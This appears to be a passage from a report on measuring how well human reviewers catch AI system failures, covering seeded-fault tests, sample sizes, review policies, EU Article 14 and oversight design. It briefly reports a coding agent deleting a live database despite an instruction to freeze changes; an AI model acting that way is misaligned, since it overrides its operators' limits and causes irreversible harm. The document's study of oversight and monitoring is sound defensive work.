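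The example combines results from different tasks, and the advantage may not last. The researchers had software list the facts in a consultation and check the note for each one, or gave a model more room to reason through such a list. The best of these methods caught between a quarter and a little over a third of omissions, which is already in the same range as the doctors.

Anthropic's experiment is the most direct test because human testers and a software classifier judged the same commands, and the testers did worse. Adding the testers' rejections to the classifier's would have raised the catch rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

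Those testers had little information that the classifier lacked. Human reviewers should be most useful when they have information the software lacks, as a developer or a patient's own doctor might, and enough time to use it. To count a reviewer toward a reliability target alongside an automated check, a deployer would need to know what share of the failures missed by the software the reviewer catches. For Anthropic's testers, that share was about 5%.

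## Measuring the human check and setting the target by it

A deployer can measure a reviewer's catch rate by hiding known errors in the reviewer's normal work and counting how many they catch. Breast-screening researchers and Anthropic have each done this for a study. An organisation whose reliability target depends on a reviewer would need to do this regularly, with enough errors to support the catch rate it claims.

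### Planting the faults

A *seeded fault* is a known error planted among real items. The test has six steps:

1. Collect realistic faults, preferably ones the AI system has made before, and include omissions.
2. Decide what counts as stopping a fault.
3. Hide the faults in ordinary work at the usual volume, keep them rare, and make sure a missed one can't cause harm.
4. Count the faults the reviewer stops and the sound items the reviewer rejects.
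5. Report the lower confidence bound on the catch rate, which allows for luck.
6. Repeat the test when the volume, the reviewers or the AI model changes.

The choice of fault and the definition of a catch both affect the result. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people supervised an AI agent whose work contained silent defects. One defect ignored refunds instead of subtracting them, and rerunning the example supplied with the task might not expose it. In 23 cases, participants made only generic checks like that. In 35 cases, they produced evidence that could have revealed the defect, but the study's resolution rates imply that they fixed it in only about 28 of these.

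The approval mechanism needs testing too. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends injecting the failures an approval gate is supposed to handle and tracing each one to its final effect. The tester checks whether the reviewer receives the necessary evidence, whether a rejection blocks every route to the action, and whether a modified action needs new approval. The author's own approval queue failed this audit, even though it was meant to reserve certain decisions for people.

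Planting faults in front of a reviewer tests only that reviewer. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes planting them across all of a company's AI agent activity and counting those that neither software nor people identify. The count would include faults that never reach a person, which could be nearly all of them. The paper estimates that people review 0.00005–0.0001% of roughly 50–100 million transcripts a week, or about 50 transcripts. Even a reviewer who caught every fault in those 50 would add almost nothing unless software had selected the transcripts that contained faults.

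### How many faults a test needs

If a reviewer's true catch rate is *c* and the outcomes are independent, the chance of catching all *n* planted faults is *c*ⁿ. A reviewer with a catch rate of exactly 90% would catch 29 out of 29 only 4.7% of the time, because 0.9²⁹ = 0.047. So 29 catches without a miss support a claim of at least 90% with 95% confidence. In general,

faults needed = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(catch rate claimed), rounded up

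A claim of 99% needs 299 faults and a claim of 99.9% needs 2,995. Srivastava (2026), in *R-BED*, a proposed method for deciding whether to deploy an AI system, gives the same three numbers. The test has to be larger if the reviewer misses any:

| Faults missed | Faults needed to support 90% | Faults needed to support 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 299 |
| 1 | 46 | 473 |
| 2 | 61 | 628 |

A reviewer who catches 95% of faults has only a 23% chance of passing the smallest test, which requires catching all 29 faults, so a deployer who expects to prove a 90% catch rate should plan a test with more faults.

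The faults also have to differ from one another. If a deployer makes 299 faults by rewording the same ten, the test gives little evidence of whether the reviewer would catch an eleventh. Chatrath and colleagues apply a similar rule to AI agents, treating repeated runs of one task as a single case.

The lower bound then replaces the assumed catch rate in the residual-rate formula. Suppose a system fails once in 100 actions and a person reviews every action. If the reviewer stops 54 of 60 planted faults, the observed catch rate is 90% but the lower bound is about 81%. The deployer can then defend a residual failure rate of about one in 530, not the one in 1,000 implied by the observed rate. Catching all 60 would raise the bound to 95% and the defensible rate to about one in 2,050. To support a target of one in 10,000, the reviewer would have to catch 299 out of 299 planted faults. Otherwise,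 the deployer must improve the system or accept a less demanding target.

### Objections to planted faults

These tests can take a long time. If planted faults make up 1% of items, a reviewer who handles 100 items a day needs 29 working days for the smaller test and more than a year for the larger one. Ten reviewers could finish the larger test in about six weeks, but the team average might hide a weak reviewer. Planting more faults would shorten the test but probably overstate the catch rate, because people tend to catch more of what they see often. If real failures occur once in 1,000 items, adding 1% already makes failures about 11 times as common.

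It takes much less time to find out that a reviewer is poor. A reviewer who catches 90% of faults would miss five or more out of ten in only about one in 600 ten-fault tests. A deployer could therefore detect a catch rate as low as that of Anthropic's testers within a couple of weeks.

Reviewers might also learn to spot the test. Srivastava concedes that seeded-error tests are costly and that people can game them. In *Looks Fine to Me*, participants resolved 27.8% of the defects in the first round and 51.4% in the second. They may have become better supervisors or just learned to expect planted defects. Ghanem advises keeping the set of test faults confidential and rotating it. Regular testing could make reviewers more alert, but the measured rate might then hold only while the testing continues.

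It is harder to know whether planted faults resemble real ones. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers to test AI reviewers. Litvak acknowledges that nobody knows how closely the mix of planted errors matches the errors in real papers. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues more generally that nobody can list all the ways a flexible agent might fail.

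Records of real failures can be used to check the results of planted-fault tests. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that companies record whether people reviewed each AI output, what defects it had, how severe they were, and whether they were found during review, before release or after release. If review found 40 defects and ten more were found later, the catch rate was at most 80%. If another ten are still undiscovered, it was 67%. If reviewers caught a much larger share of planted faults than the upper limit for real defects, that would suggest the planted faults were too easy to find.

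### What happens to a target when reviewers make mistakes

The two agents that Chatrath and colleagues compared at a 76% reliability target were OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5. The researchers also chose new review policies for success rates other than the 90% they had assumed:

| Assumed success of review | Cases reviewed, GPT-5.4 | Cases reviewed, Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
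| 80% | 68.8% | 41.6% |
| 85% | 49.9% | 29.6% |
| 90% | 39.2% | 29.6% |
| 95% | 29.3% | 25.6% |
| 100% | 27.2% | 25.6% |

*A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* assumes perfect reviewers, and under that assumption the two systems are almost tied. When reviewers are 80% reliable, the gap is 27 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 5's stated confidence better separates its right answers from its wrong ones, so it can leave more answers unreviewed and still meet the target. A buyer can't tell how much that advantage is worth without knowing how good the reviewers are.

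The 80% row may still be too optimistic, because it holds the reviewers' success rate fixed as their workload grows. Moving from 39.2% to 68.8% gives them about 75% more cases. If the extra work makes them less accurate, they will have to review even more cases.

Suppose a clinic tested its reviewers and they resolved 90 of 100 cases. The lower bound on their success rate would be about 84%, and Chatrath and colleagues recommend using that bound in this situation. Both of the original policies would still qualify, because GPT-5.4's requires a success rate of at least 80.5% and Claude Sonnet 5's requires at least 67.7%.

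### Two proposals for when to credit a reviewer

Srivastava would give a human check no credit until somebody has measured it with seeded errors at a realistic workload. The test measures how often reviewers detect errors, approve wrong recommendations and reject right ones, and how quickly they escalate a problem. The deployer sets the thresholds beforehand, and each result must meet its threshold even at the unfavourable end of its confidence interval. A reviewer who can't block or reverse the action fails outright. If the possible harm is severe or irreversible, a team's measurement of its own reviewers doesn't count.

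*R-BED* also has rules for when a result expires. A major change to the AI model invalidates evidence that depends critically on it, and a minor change requires a new test. A catch rate surely depends critically on the model, since the model determines what errors reach the reviewer. Srivastava admits that the rules don't yet cover many small changes that add up.

When the workload exceeds reviewers' capacity, the default response is to escalate the decision to a higher authority. Under the framework's definition, the system may do only what it already has permission to do, which could include producing more work for the overloaded reviewers until somebody decides. A deployer relying on those reviewers would need a stricter rule that slows or stops the system at once.

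Ghanem lists seven conditions for effective review, each with an indicator:

| Condition | Indicator |
|---|---|
| Competence | Catch rate on seeded faults without AI help |
| Time | Typical review time compared with the time available |
| Information | Missing fields in decision records |
| Judgement before the AI's verdict | Share of decisions where the reviewer recorded a view first |
| Vigilance | Seeded-fault catch rate over time, and overrides compared with the AI's known error rate |
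| Independence from the builders | Reporting lines and conflicts of interest |
| Authority to halt the system | Time taken to stop it in drills |

Only the indicators for competence and vigilance involve counting the failures a reviewer catches. A reviewer could have plenty of time, complete records and an independent manager, and still miss most failures. The other indicators are more useful for explaining a poor catch rate than for predicting a good one.

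Neither proposal has evidence that it improves decisions. Srivastava uses an invented refund agent as an example and states seven untested hypotheses, including that teams can keep the required records at an acceptable cost. Ghanem draws on published experiments but reports no new ones. Even so, a deployer could adopt the seeded-fault tests without the rest of either framework.

### Article 14 and Ben Green's critique

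EU law does not require a test of this kind. According to the European Commission, under Article 14 of the AI Act the people overseeing a high-risk system should be aware of automation bias. But awareness may not be enough, since the clinicians in the chest X-ray experiment followed wrong advice even after a warning.

Article 14's rule that two people must separately verify certain biometric matches doesn't guarantee a high catch rate either. If each person accepts 20% of false matches, both would accept 4% if their judgments were independent, but 12% if their judgments had what THERP classes as high dependence. Like the FDA's guidance, Article 14 covers what a reviewer can do and know but doesn't address how many errors the reviewer stops.

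These duties do not apply yet. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the rules to 2 December 2027 for some high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for others, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). EU officials had proposed a delay partly because the supporting technical standards were not ready. Those standards could still specify how to test an overseer.

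Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) compares 41 such policies with research on how people work with computers. According to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, Green concluded that people generally could not perform the functions the policies gave them. He also argues that requiring oversight can do harm by creating a false sense of security, which lets agencies adopt flawed algorithms and avoid responsibility for the damage.

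This is a strong criticism of untested oversight, but some human checks work. Doctors, for example, corrected most of the significant errors in speech-generated notes. Gaube and colleagues cite Green and accept that effective oversight may sometimes be impossible. They say organisations have to design oversight, using trained people who have the time and power to intervene, and they judge it by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe. An agency that measured this would have an answer to the charge that its oversight gives false security.

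Ghanem also replies that people are still needed to decide what a system should do, answer for it and stop it. That may justify keeping them, but it doesn't justify assuming they have a high catch rate. Measuring the catch rate also leaves part of Green's critique unanswered, because catching 99% of an algorithm's errors doesn't make the algorithm fair or show that a government should use it.

### Changing the job

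If reviewers stop too few faults to meet the target, the deployer can change their task. The previous section described a reviewer who has 480 minutes for 400 items, eight of them faulty, and who skims them all and stops about 1.5 faults. The table shows four changes to that example, using the same search curve and assuming that the reviewer is equally good at finding whichever faults remain.

| Design | Assumption | Harmful faults that get through per 400 items |
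|---|---|---|
| Skim everything | None of the changes below | 6.5 |
| Fewer, weightier approvals | The reviewer sees 100 items containing seven of the faults | 4.1 |
| Cap on volume | 100 items a day, so the work takes four days | 3.6 |
| Limits on actions | Half of the faults can no longer cause harm | 3.2 |
| Automated first check | Software stops three-quarters of the faults | 1.6 |

The order depends on these invented assumptions. A deployer can also combine the limits, the automated check and the selected approvals, which would leave about 0.5 harmful faults if each worked as well on the faults left by the others as it does alone.

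Reducing the number of approvals helps most if the remaining ones come at points where a person can see what is going wrong, which may be why Claude Code users reject plans far more often than commands. Wang and colleagues studied 95 failed agent runs and found that the error typically occurred 18% of the way through. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed. These figures are provisional because an AI model did the annotation, but they suggest that an early checkpoint is better than an approval at the end. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* also calls for supervision while an agent is working, because reviewing only its output does not reliably catch its errors.

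Limiting what an agent can do reduces the harm from failures that everyone misses. Ghanem suggests that an accountable person define in advance which reversible actions an agent may take alone, such as placing an automatically expiring block on a suspicious connection. People would audit a sample of these actions afterwards. He predicts that at high volume this would catch more failures than having people approve every action, but nobody has tested the prediction. An audit also cannot replace prior approval when the harm is permanent.

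He describes a 2025 incident in which a coding agent deleted a live database despite an explicit instruction to freeze changes. The company recovered the data from a snapshot, then separated development from live data and added a mode in which the agent can only plan. Software enforces those limits whether or not a reviewer is paying attention. But operators need to be able to undo more than changes to the agent's own state. Wang and colleagues judged that restoring that state would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 runs.

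An automated first check can remove many faults before a person looks, as Claude Code's auto mode does. In Litvak's test, the best AI system found 71 of the 100 planted errors, and the systems together found 93. The remaining seven were all omissions, so the human reviewer should probably concentrate on what is missing. Litvak did not measure false alarms, which could take up much of the time saved. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* assumes in its simulation of food-aid payments that one flag in five is false, so a detector that finds more errors also gives staff more false flags to check.

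A cap on volume keeps the reviewer's workload close to the one the deployer tested. A catch rate measured at 100 items a day is poor evidence of how a reviewer will perform at 400. The cap is also the most expensive option in the table, since the same reviewer needs four days instead of one to check 400 items, and managers will be tempted to raise it whenever a queue forms. The deployer therefore has to decide beforehand what happens to items above the cap. They can wait or go to another reviewer who has passed the same test. If they go through without review, the deployer has to count them as unreviewed when calculating the residual failure rate.
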